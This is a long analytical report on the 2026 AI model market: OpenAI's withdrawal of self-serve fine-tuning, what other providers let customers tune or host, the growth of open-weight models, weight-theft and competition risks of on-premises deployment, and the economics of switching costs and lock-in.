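Fine-tuning is better at teaching habits that are hard to put into words. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* used a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters and found that prompts and retrieval weren't enough to give them a consistent personality. That's one person's experience, but examples probably do work better than rules for this sort of task.

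A tuned model can also work with shorter instructions. The job site Indeed tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations and used 80% fewer tokens in its prompts, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). With the savings in cost and time, Indeed went from sending fewer than one million messages a month to about 20 million.

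Speakers at AI Engineer (2025), a conference for developers, recommended improving the prompt first, then simplifying the task or changing the tools the model can use, and tuning the weights only if there was still room for improvement. Google and OpenAI give much the same advice. This order makes sense because a company can quickly undo a bad prompt.

Some customers want to change more than fine-tuning allows. Developers usually train a model in three stages before ordinary fine-tuning begins. Pre-training uses a very large body of general text, mid-training uses more selective material, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Amazon launched Nova Forge in December 2025 to let customers start from a saved copy, or checkpoint, of its Nova model from an earlier stage, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). Unlike the checkpoints in an OpenAI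 fine-tuning job, these come from Amazon's own training of the model.

Starting earlier lets a customer mix its data with Amazon's while the model is still acquiring general knowledge. This is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses some of its general ability when it is trained on a lot of specialised material. A chemical company with years of laboratory reports might need this, but the insurer wouldn't.

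OpenAI has done similar work by arrangement with individual customers. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, had tried prompts, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning, but found that these did not give the model enough knowledge of case law. OpenAI then trained a custom model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal material, changing every stage of training and using feedback from lawyers. This kind of access requires a partnership with the provider, and few companies have that much data.

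### OpenAI's fine-tuning service from 2021 to 2027

OpenAI first let developers fine-tune GPT-3 in 2021. It launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. That month, OpenAI also announced a service in which its own engineers helped with the tuning. At the time, it expected the vast majority of organisations to eventually have customised models.

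OpenAI later added preference tuning and training with images. It introduced reinforcement tuning in a research programme in December 2024, according to The Decoder, and opened it to verified organisations the following year, on the small reasoning model o4-mini. This was the first of its reasoning models that customers could tune, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*. Customers who shared their training data with OpenAI got a 50% discount.

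In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) described a private trial of reinforcement tuning on GPT-5 with dozens of customers, "before wider release". That release never reached OpenAI's self-serve platform, where the newest models available were the GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025, for supervised tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement tuning. By the spring of 2026, developers who wanted a tuned model from OpenAI had to use one that was about a year old.

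OpenAI announced its withdrawal in May 2026. According to OpenAI, it had three steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the right to start new jobs.
- From 6 January 2027, nobody can start a new job on the self-serve platform.

Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day can therefore use the tuned model for about a week.

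OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January shutdown. On the same page, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but doesn't explain the difference. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date, but they have to arrange this with the sales team.

OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning.

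Developers had other theories. One in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* thought OpenAI had set tuning aside until it had more computing power to spare. Another asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once the base model was gone. In a separate thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer guessed that OpenAI was saving money and complained that the decision removed much of the reason to use its services.

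The theory about computing power is plausible, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. A base model has to stay in service for the customers who tuned it, even after most others have moved to newer models. Adapters make it cheaper to serve many customers from one base model, but they don't help if only a few still use it.

Customers can still tune OpenAI models through Microsoft. In May 2026, the month of OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft made reinforcement tuning of GPT-5, one of OpenAI's newer models, generally available on its own platform, but only to customers it invites.

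Microsoft also supports older tuned models for longer. It will run tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until 31 March 2027, according to the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Tuned models in the GPT-4.1 family will run for a year after Microsoft stops accepting training jobs. OpenAI customers can't move their tuned models to Microsoft, so they have to take their training data there and train new ones.

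### What other providers offer in late 2026

Google now offers the broadest self-serve fine-tuning among the large American developers of closed models. On 19 October 2026, it made supervised tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November. Customers can run the tuned models in the United States, in the European Union or on Google's global service, and have been able to reserve capacity for them since early November. Google also offers preference and reinforcement tuning for some Gemini models.

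These models are all from the smaller, cheaper Flash line. Google's October and November announcements don't extend tuning to a Pro model or to Gemini 4, its newest generation. Customers had been able to tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some had trouble with the change of generation. In the Google forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, one customer had tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models in a live product. Those models were then due to shut down on 17 June 2026, and the customer had no Gemini 3 model to tune as a replacement. The general release came four months after that date.

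Anthropic has offered much less. It let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, through Amazon Bedrock. The service became generally available in November 2024 in a single AWS region in Oregon. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* promised better results on specialised work such as classification and using a company's own software interfaces.

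This option seems to have ended. *Claude Haiku 3*, a page that tracks model lifecycles, gives 20 April 2026 as the model's retirement date and Claude Haiku 4.5 as its replacement. Sawers wrote a month later that companies could still tune Claude through Bedrock, but he didn't name a model. AWS sets its own retirement dates, so existing customers may have had longer. Neither Anthropic nor AWS appears to have opened a newer Claude model to tuning, so a company that wants to tune one should confirm that it can before relying on Sawers's remark.

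Amazon gives the deepest access to its own models. Through Nova Forge, AWS supplies customers with data sorted by subject, so they can choose what to mix with their own. They can also run reinforcement training with their own scoring systems, and AWS provides tools for adding safeguards during training and when the model is in use. Customers run the finished model through Bedrock like any other. According to Amazon, they could build on Nova 2 Lite at launch and had early access to Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni. SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke 'Novella' frontier models* (2025) reported a price of $100,000 a year, so the service doesn't suit small trials.

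Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so customers can often tune them without its help. Microsoft also lists Mistral Nemo, Ministral-3B and the November 2024 version of Mistral Large among the models it will tune as a managed service. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, retired fine-tuning on its own platform in September 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced its withdrawal.

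| Provider | What customers can tune | Through whom | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, until 6 January 2027 | OpenAI | Existing active customers |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, by reinforcement tuning | Microsoft | Invited customers |
| Google | Several Gemini 3 Flash and Flash Lite models | Google Cloud | Google Cloud customers |
| Amazon | Nova models, from early checkpoints onward | AWS | Nova Forge subscribers |
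| Anthropic | Formerly Claude 3 Haiku; apparently no newer model | AWS | Apparently nobody new |
| Mistral | Mistral Nemo, Ministral-3B, Mistral Large (2411) | Microsoft | Microsoft customers |
| Cohere | Nothing on its own platform since September 2025 | None | Nobody |

### Does a tuned model still beat a better one?

OpenAI's explanation is essentially that a new model with a good prompt now does most of what customers used to need tuning for. In earlier years, it published large gains from tuning. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, worked with OpenAI for several weeks to tune GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. Compared with GPT-4, the tuned model's conversation summaries were 35% better, it was 33% more accurate at recognising what callers wanted, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. Harvey's custom model gave 83% more factual responses, and lawyers preferred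 its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. Accordance, which works on tax and accounting, reported a 40% improvement from reinforcement tuning.

OpenAI published these numbers while it was selling the service, and it had an incentive to choose its most successful customers. A 40% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 70% of questions answered correctly, or from 10% to 14%. The SK Telecom and Harvey results also compare a customised model with GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. They're decent evidence that training helped at the time, but they don't show whether a company today should tune an old model or switch to a new one.

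To find out whether a tuned older model is still worth keeping for its quality, a company would need to test it on the same unseen cases as a newer model with the best prompt its engineers can write. If the newer model can be tuned as well, the company should test that version too. Suppose an insurer's tuned GPT-4.1 mini gets 94% of claim codes right and an untuned newer model gets 95%. The insurer would have little reason to keep the old model for its quality, but it still wouldn't know whether tuning the new one would bring it to 98%.

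Cost can also determine whether fine-tuning is worthwhile. If it shortens prompts by 80%, as it did for Indeed, the tuned model costs less on input as long as its price per token is less than five times that of the alternative. This advantage has probably shrunk since 2024, because hosts now often store the repeated part of a prompt and charge less to reuse it. Gemini 4 does this automatically for repeated openings of 4,096 tokens or more. Tuned models can also cost more per token than the originals. A company with short prompts, or only a few thousand requests a month, would struggle to recover the cost of the time its engineers spend on training data.

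OpenAI's explanation therefore seems right for many ordinary customers, especially those who used tuning to make a model stick to a format. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, similarly thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users compared with better prompts, tools and quality control. Tessl, which published Sawers's article, has some commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for managing what surrounds a model, but Abdullin's point about cost doesn't depend on who published it.

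The fall in demand for fine-tuning is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI never let most customers tune GPT-5 or anything newer. They had to choose between a tuned old model and an untuned new one, and more of them chose the new one as new models improved. Customers may still have had a use for a tuned GPT-5.5, even though a tuned GPT-4.1 lost ground to the untuned version. Google opened four newer Flash models to tuning in two months, which suggests that it still sees demand, at least for small and fast models.

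Laurie Voss, who works at the AI monitoring company Arize, thinks customers have split into two groups. A few companies with their own specialists, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while everybody else works on prompts, tools and tests. Microsoft's figures for tuned GPT-4o models fit this fairly well, since it reported trillions of tokens but only hundreds of customers. Invitation-only tuning of GPT-5 and a $100,000 subscription to Nova Forge also make more sense if the remaining demand for tuning comes from a small group with a lot of data and money.

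On this reading, OpenAI left the part of the market where better prompts had replaced most tuning, but also shut out some smaller customers who still needed it. The number of those customers depends on how much better a tuned GPT-5 performs than the same model with a good prompt. OpenAI had dozens of customers testing that kind of tuning in October 2025, so it probably knows how large the difference is.

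## Whether wider access improves a provider's competitive position

The business case for letting customers host or fine-tune a closed model rests on four premises:

1. Some customers cannot or will not use a model on somebody else's machines.
2. These customers turn to open-weight models instead.
3. Self-hosting or fine-tuning would win them over, or keep them from leaving.
4. The extra income would exceed the cost of supporting them, using machines less efficiently and exposing the weights to theft.

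A provider gains only if all four conditions hold. There is good evidence that such customers exist and that open-weight models are growing quickly, but much less evidence that the two are connected.

### How many customers refuse hosted models

Complaints about hosted models increased in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic began keeping all conversations with its most powerful models for 30 days. An adviser quoted in *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". He spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic, which also gave him little reason to exaggerate.

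In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay titled "The Reverse Information Paradox". The title plays on an idea from a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow, as PPC Land explains. Arrow's paradox is that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay for it. In Nadella's version, the buyer of AI has to reveal what it knows to get useful answers, so it gives up knowledge as well as money. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, gave a similar warning that month.

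Nadella has a commercial interest in this argument. Microsoft rents out machines that can run open-weight models, as Landymore (2026) points out in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out*. It also wants to license its own models to companies that would keep improving them, Nadella said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data, but security specialists told Forlini that the labs might still learn from how customers work in subtler ways. If so, a closed model that runs on the customer's premises and sends nothing back would prevent that about as well as an open-weight one.

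Nvidia, Palantir and others have acted on these worries by restricting their employees' use of advanced models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays a report by The Information. Such companies limit which models employees may use, and for which tasks, but they can still buy a great deal from OpenAI or Anthropic.

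Few companies seem to be planning to run models themselves. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed 102 people in September who worked for or consulted to organisations with at least 100 employees. Of the 62 who named a computing platform they might adopt within a year, 31% were considering Google Cloud. Only 8% (about five people) were considering their own cluster of AI chips, on-premises or in rented space, and 5% (about three) an open-source system they would manage themselves. The survey may have missed some demand, because someone interested in an AWS AI Factory would probably have answered "AWS".

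Worries about data can also lead companies to choose closed models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for Wang, Kahl and Xu's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (2026). The Decoder reported that more than a third preferred closed models, and that their technology chiefs' reasons included data security, faster improvements and a shortage of AI specialists. Some presumably trust a large provider's security team more than their own.

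Some customers therefore refuse hosted models, but they are probably a small minority. They include governments and banks, which can spend a lot, so a provider might still want them.

### What the growth of open-weight models measures

Most of the usage data comes from companies with something to sell. Vercel and Databricks sell gateways, which record a company's requests and pass them to different AI models. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, publishes market surveys. For its mid-2025 survey, Menlo Ventures (2025) asked respondents how much of their AI work each model handled and gave more weight to larger applications. According to BigDATAwire, the survey had 150 respondents, all technical leaders.

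The 2026 figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and Databricks. The Databricks index covers more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported Vercel's August figure in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and Blake (2026) reported the Databricks figures in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.

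| Publisher | What it measured | Period | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | AI workloads of 150 surveyed leaders | Mid-2025 | 13% |
| Menlo Ventures | Business usage | 2025 to 2026 | From 11% to 19% |
| Vercel | Tokens through its gateway | April, June and August 2026 | 11%, 29% and 56% |
| Databricks | Tokens through its gateway | July to November 2026 | From 7.3% to 30.9% |

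The levels differ because the samples differ. A company that installs a gateway has already decided to use several models, so it is more likely than most to try an open-weight one. A few heavy users can also skew the totals. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's business customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, yet these models processed 29% of all tokens. But all the data show growth, and the growth is too large to dismiss as marketing.

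Capgemini, a consultancy, found that 58% of 259 executives expected to use open-weight models more, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). Answers like these deserve some caution, because 27% of those who answered VentureBeat's survey couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

This growth doesn't necessarily come from customers who refuse to let data leave their buildings, because gateways largely send requests to models that another company hosts. A firm that replaces Claude with an open-weight model through Vercel still sends its prompts over the internet to a different host. Companies that run a model on their own servers without a gateway don't appear in this data.

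Price explains the gateway figures better. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens but less than 4% of spending, which implies that an open-weight token cost at most about a tenth as much as a closed one. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* also reports an earlier finding that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace rose and fell with their relative prices and capabilities.

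### The gap in quality and cost

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by four months, which sounds like a small gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes open-weight models as more competitive than ever. Databricks sells access to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and advertised that the model ranked fourth, with a score of 57, on an index compiled by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

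The gap can still matter a lot in practice. Amazon's open-weight Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Suppose Claude costs $1 per task and fails 15 times in 100, while Ergo costs 10 cents and fails 35 times. Over 100 tasks, Ergo saves $90 but produces 20 more failures. It is therefore the better buy only if each failure costs the company less than $4.50 to find and fix, which pays for only a few minutes of an engineer's time.

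The company could also use both models. If its software can detect failures automatically, the company can give every task to Ergo first and send only the 35 failures to Claude, for a total of $45. Combining models this way may help explain why open-weight usage and spending on closed models both rose in 2026. Menlo found that the leading labs' share of business spending on AI deployment rose from 50% to 69% in a year.

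In December, Nadella argued that AI was already capable enough for much office work and that firms should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*. For easy tasks, a closed model on the customer's premises would compete with free open-weight models, and its price would be hard to justify. Its best market is work that is too confidential to send outside the firm and too hard for an open-weight model, such as looking for security flaws in a bank's payment software.

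### Which customers wider access could win

A customer that has switched to an open-weight model to save money has little reason to come back for an on-premises version of a closed one. To run Claude in an AI Factory, for example, the customer would still have to pay for Claude and would also need a dedicated set of machines.

Wider access makes it easier to win customers that worry about confidential data, but the provider may be able to win them more cheaply without putting machines on their premises. In August 2026, after Anthropic's change of policy, OpenAI reminded business customers that it offered zero data retention, a promise not to store their prompts and answers. It also previewed a system that lets them keep data in their own storage. These options won't satisfy an organisation whose data may not leave the building, but they may satisfy many of the companies that complained in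 June.

Current on-premises offers do little for a customer that fears losing the model, since AWS and Google manage them and can still withdraw them. Nadella advised companies with this concern to keep records of how employees use AI, so that they could eventually train their own open-weight models, and to separate their data and tools from any one model. On CNN, he said a firm without this kind of control "will not remain a firm". A closed model that a customer can tune but not take elsewhere doesn't meet his standard.

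Fine-tuning could also win a provider some customers. Demand for it has fallen at OpenAI, but that is weak evidence of how many customers fine-tuning could win, because most of OpenAI's customers could tune only its older models.

Market shares are a rough test. Until December 2026, Google gave customers far more access than Anthropic did to on-premises models and fine-tuning. Yet Menlo found that Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%.

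The shares of API spending suggest that quality matters more than access to most buyers. If access were a major reason for choosing a provider, Google should have done better. Anthropic may have won this business with better models, particularly for coding, and might have won even more with wider access. The spending figures may also leave out on-premises sales of Gemini.

Menlo's investment in Anthropic is a reason for caution about its figures, and investors' surveys disagree about who leads the market. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models, far more than Menlo estimated. The two firms surveyed different companies and counted different things. VentureBeat found Google ahead. Among companies that use AI in production, 68% used Google Cloud, Gemini or both, while 41% used OpenAI. Google's total could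 include companies that used Google Cloud but not Gemini.

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' API usage in production. This probably isn't independent support for Menlo's figures, because Menlo's 2025 shares for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also add up to 88%. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and benefits from worries about market concentration.

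Keeping existing customers may be a weaker reason to widen access than winning new ones. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. But companies have since become more willing to use several models at once, so a provider can now lose much of a customer's work even if the customer stays.

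### What a provider puts at risk

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj's *Old Moats for New Models* offers a way to think about the downsides. It builds on David Teece's 1986 theory that who profits from an innovation depends on two factors. One is appropriability, the innovator's ability to control the knowledge behind the innovation. The other is control of complementary assets, the other things a company needs to sell it.

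Patents do little to protect AI models, the economists argue, because researchers have published many of the main ideas and the field moves faster than patent offices. Developers rely instead on secret weights, unpublished details of their training data, and practical know-how that engineers learn on the job. Azoulay and colleagues don't expect secrecy to keep strong rivals out for long. They expect a few firms to dominate anyway, because those firms control six complementary assets:

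- computing power for training
- the capacity to serve models to customers
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- private training data
- feedback from users that improves the model

Someone who stole Claude's weights from a customer's building would get today's Claude but almost none of these assets. They couldn't train its successor. Much of the stolen model's commercial value might also disappear within a year, because open-weight models are so close behind. The provider could still lose a lot of money in the meantime, and rivals could study the weights to improve their own models.

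The closest real case is Meta's Llama. In early 2023, Meta began accepting requests for access to the model, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. Within a month, outside developers had released versions that followed instructions better or ran on smaller machines. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or one of its direct descendants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still found many customers for their closed models after the leak.

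A leak could harm Anthropic more than the Llama leak harmed Meta, because Anthropic's main product is access to Claude, while Meta wasn't selling access to Llama and had no sales to lose. However, a reputable cloud company would be unlikely to sell a stolen Claude, which would limit the damage among the large businesses that pay most.

A writer for the newsletter Forward Future thinks appropriability, a company's ability to capture the profits from its innovations, is weak in AI because models are hard to protect and easy to learn from. If so, a provider that puts weights on customers' premises exposes less than it seems to, because rivals can already learn a good deal from the model's answers. The provider would also have less profit to protect.

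A provider also learns less when customers run its model themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic collect information about how customers use their services even when they don't train on business data, according to Tom's Hardware. They would probably get less of it from a model hosted at a customer's own site, and none if that site is air-gapped.

Self-hosting also reduces economies of scale. In a shared data centre, one customer can use capacity that another doesn't need at that hour, while a bank's private machines may sit idle all night. If the bank pays for the machines, it bears most of this cost, but the chips still aren't available to anyone else. Demand for AI computing seems to be growing faster than supply, so a provider has to consider what those chips would earn elsewhere. However, an on-premises customer supplies its own space and power, which are also scarce.

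### What the providers' own choices suggest

No large provider has published its profit from self-hosting or fine-tuning. The providers' choices give some indication of what they expect, and those choices vary with what each company sells.

Google and Amazon have widened access the most, and both sell cloud services as well as models. Microsoft, another cloud company, still offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models while OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have offered less access, depend much more on selling models.

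Azoulay and colleagues anticipated part of this when they suggested that the best hope for competition might be a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to help the rest of its business. Such a company could sell services built on the model, use improvements made by outsiders, influence industry standards and attract researchers. They had Meta in mind and doubted that it would keep giving its models away. Amazon now fits the description fairly well, because a customer that runs Ergo on AWS still pays AWS for the machines.

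So wider access is probably more profitable for a company that also sells the machines. Anthropic had another reason to start with AWS, which already held copies of Claude's weights for Amazon Bedrock. Letting AWS install the same model in AI Factories adds places where thieves could try to steal the weights, but Anthropic doesn't have to trust a new host.

Because Google also sells the machines, its decision to expand tuning is weak evidence that OpenAI would profit from doing the same.

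### Whether on-premises AI is worth buying

Wider access can help a provider only if customers think the product is worth its price. Gates (2026) calls on-premises AI "costly, slow, and quickly outdated" in a TechRadar opinion piece, *Running on-premise in an agentic world*. AWS's delivery times support part of this criticism. By the time an AI Factory is running, a leading open-weight model may have caught up with the closed model the customer wanted.

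Idle machines are a large part of the cost. In VentureBeat's survey, 81% of companies running AI in production said their AI chips sat idle at least half the time. An owned machine that is busy half the time costs about twice as much per answer as one that is always busy. At that level of use, renting by the request is cheaper unless the rental price per answer is more than double the cost on a fully used machine. VentureBeat's figure may include rented chips, though, so it doesn't show that owners waste more than renters.

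Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of Oxide Computer, which sells racks of computers for customers' own data centres, disagrees with Gates. In *Model plane shifts on-prem as agentic AI favors owning compute* (Knight, 2026), he says that companies above a certain size want to own their computers, mainly to save money but almost as much to control where models run. AI agents strengthen his case because they can keep machines busy after employees go home. Cantrill gave no figure for the size at which ownership starts to pay.

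Both can be right about different customers. A hospital that asks a model a few thousand questions a day would leave expensive chips idle, while a bank that runs agents around the clock might save money by owning the chips. The complaint about outdated technology applies more to the hardware than to the model, since AI Factories get new models at the same time as AWS's regions.

Cantrill expects companies to run open-weight models on their own machines. Once a company has paid for the hardware and the staff to run it, an open-weight model adds little cost, while a closed one has to be good enough to justify the extra cost. Rob Gregory, the security chief at the advisory firm Optiv, told Forlini that when running models in-house, "You're trading control for responsibility".

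### Who gains when Amazon or Google supplies the equipment

When a bank runs Claude in an AI Factory, Anthropic reaches a customer that might otherwise have refused Claude, without building a business that installs and repairs servers. AWS gets the contract for the machines and the direct relationship with the bank. If the bank later replaces Claude with an OpenAI model or Ergo, Anthropic loses the customer but AWS keeps it.

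This gives AWS a strong position in negotiations with Anthropic, especially since Amazon also develops competing models. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes a similar strategy, in which a company opens part of its platform but keeps control of "chokepoints" that others have to pass through. Azoulay and colleagues worried that the owners of leading models would control the start-ups that build applications on them. When models run on customers' premises, the cloud companies could have the same kind of power over the models' owners. Google's position is simpler, because it owns both Gemini and the software that runs it.

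Competition authorities had examined partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers before AI Factories existed. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of the developers' revenue or equity, along with some consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had committed to spend much of the money they received from their partners on those partners' cloud services.

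The FTC's staff identified three risks. Developers that partner with cloud companies might find it more expensive to switch to another cloud, other developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, and the cloud companies might learn sensitive technical and business information that their rivals couldn't get. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships under merger law and did not open a full investigation into any of them. In 2024, it decided that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not meet the legal conditions for a merger review. In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not acquired control. In each case, the CMA decided only whether merger law applied, not whether the partnership was good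 for competition.

A separate CMA inquiry into cloud services was more critical, concluding in July 2025 that competition in the UK market was not working well and that AWS and Microsoft each had a share of 30% to 40%. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose special rules on their conduct.

AI Factories make the FTC staff's concerns more pressing. If Anthropic wanted to leave AWS, it would now have to find another company able to install and run Claude in customers' buildings, or persuade those customers to go back to the cloud.

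## Lock-in and the cost of leaving

Anthropic would find it expensive to leave a partner. A firm that has built a product on Claude or GPT would also find it expensive to switch to a rival's model, because it would have to redo a good deal of work. Economists call the cost of that work a switching cost. A customer is locked in when switching costs keep it with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

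### What a customer has to pay for again

A buyer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one, according to *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economic research. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives examples such as the bother of moving a bank account or the time it takes to learn new software.

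Some of these costs are learning costs, which a customer incurs once for each supplier. A developer that has written prompts for Gemini and kept its old ones for Claude can go back to Claude with relatively little work. Others are transactional costs, which recur with every switch. A company that returns rented machines and later wants them back has to pay for delivery and installation again.

For a company that builds on AI models, the main costs are these:

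| What the customer has | What it must do to use a rival's model |
|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Adjust the prompts to the new model, rerun the tests and review the results |
| A tuned model | Train a new one, if the rival allows tuning |
| Tool integrations | Change the code that connects the model to the company's software |
| Stored data | Export it and convert it to the formats the rival accepts |
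| Hardware | Replace machines that the old supplier takes back or that can't run the new model |
| Contracts | Pay any exit charges and repeat the legal and security checks |

Data formats can make switching models more work than expected. Retrieval systems often index a company's documents as lists of numbers produced by a provider's embedding model. Lists from different models usually can't be compared, so a company that switches models has to process all its documents again. Google told customers in November 2026 that they could skip this step when moving from the preview of Gemini Embedding 2 to the final version, because both versions produce comparable lists, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

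Tool integrations become harder to replace as a developer uses more features that only one provider has. Google now releases new features for AI agents only through its Interactions API, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*. A developer that lets Gemini run tasks in Google's managed Linux environment would have to rebuild that part of its system to switch providers.

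Prompts and tests are easy to move if the customer keeps its own copies. Some customers stored theirs in OpenAI's dashboard. In June 2026, OpenAI told them it would close its reusable-prompt and testing services on 30 November, and advised them to put the prompts in their own code and rebuild the tests in a tool called Promptfoo. The move took extra work but probably made it easier for those customers to leave OpenAI.

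### When leaving pays

A customer gains by leaving if the savings it expects, discounted because later money is worth less than money now, exceed the cost of moving:

S/(1 + r) + S/(1 + r)² + … + S/(1 + r)ᵀ > C

S is the saving per year, r the discount rate, T the number of years the saving lasts and C the one-off cost of moving. If the rival's model is better or worse, the customer has to put a money value on the difference and include it in S.

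In a hypothetical example, a company pays its provider $50,000 a month, and a rival offers an equally good model for 20% less. Switching would save the company $120,000 a year, but it would have to spend $60,000 on new prompts and tests and $40,000 on retraining a tuned model. At a discount rate of 10%, the first year's saving is worth about $109,000, which is more than the $100,000 cost of switching, so the move would pay for itself within a year.

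If the company also has a contract for dedicated hardware and would owe $200,000 for ending it early, moving costs $300,000. Three years of savings are worth about $298,000, so moving would pay off only if the rival's price stayed lower for more than three years, and few buyers of AI would count on that.

C includes only the costs that leaving causes. If the company had already paid for the machines, or owed the same $200,000 whether it stayed or left, the hardware would be no reason to stay.

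Switching costs also affect what a supplier can charge. In the simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer, two sellers with equal costs compete for one customer over two periods. Suppose serving the customer costs either seller $500,000 a year, and switching sellers would cost the customer $100,000. In the second year, the existing seller can charge just under $600,000, because the rival can't go below $500,000 and the customer would also have to pay to switch. Both sellers foresee this, so they compete for the customer in the first year until the price falls to $400,000. Leaving discounting aside, the customer pays $1 million over the two years, the same as it would have paid without switching costs.

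Lock-in need not make a customer worse off if sellers compete hard enough at the start. Farrell and Klemperer think the outcome is usually worse than this. Customers buy too much while the price is low and too little later, and sellers put less effort into winning each other's customers. On balance, they expect switching costs to raise prices.

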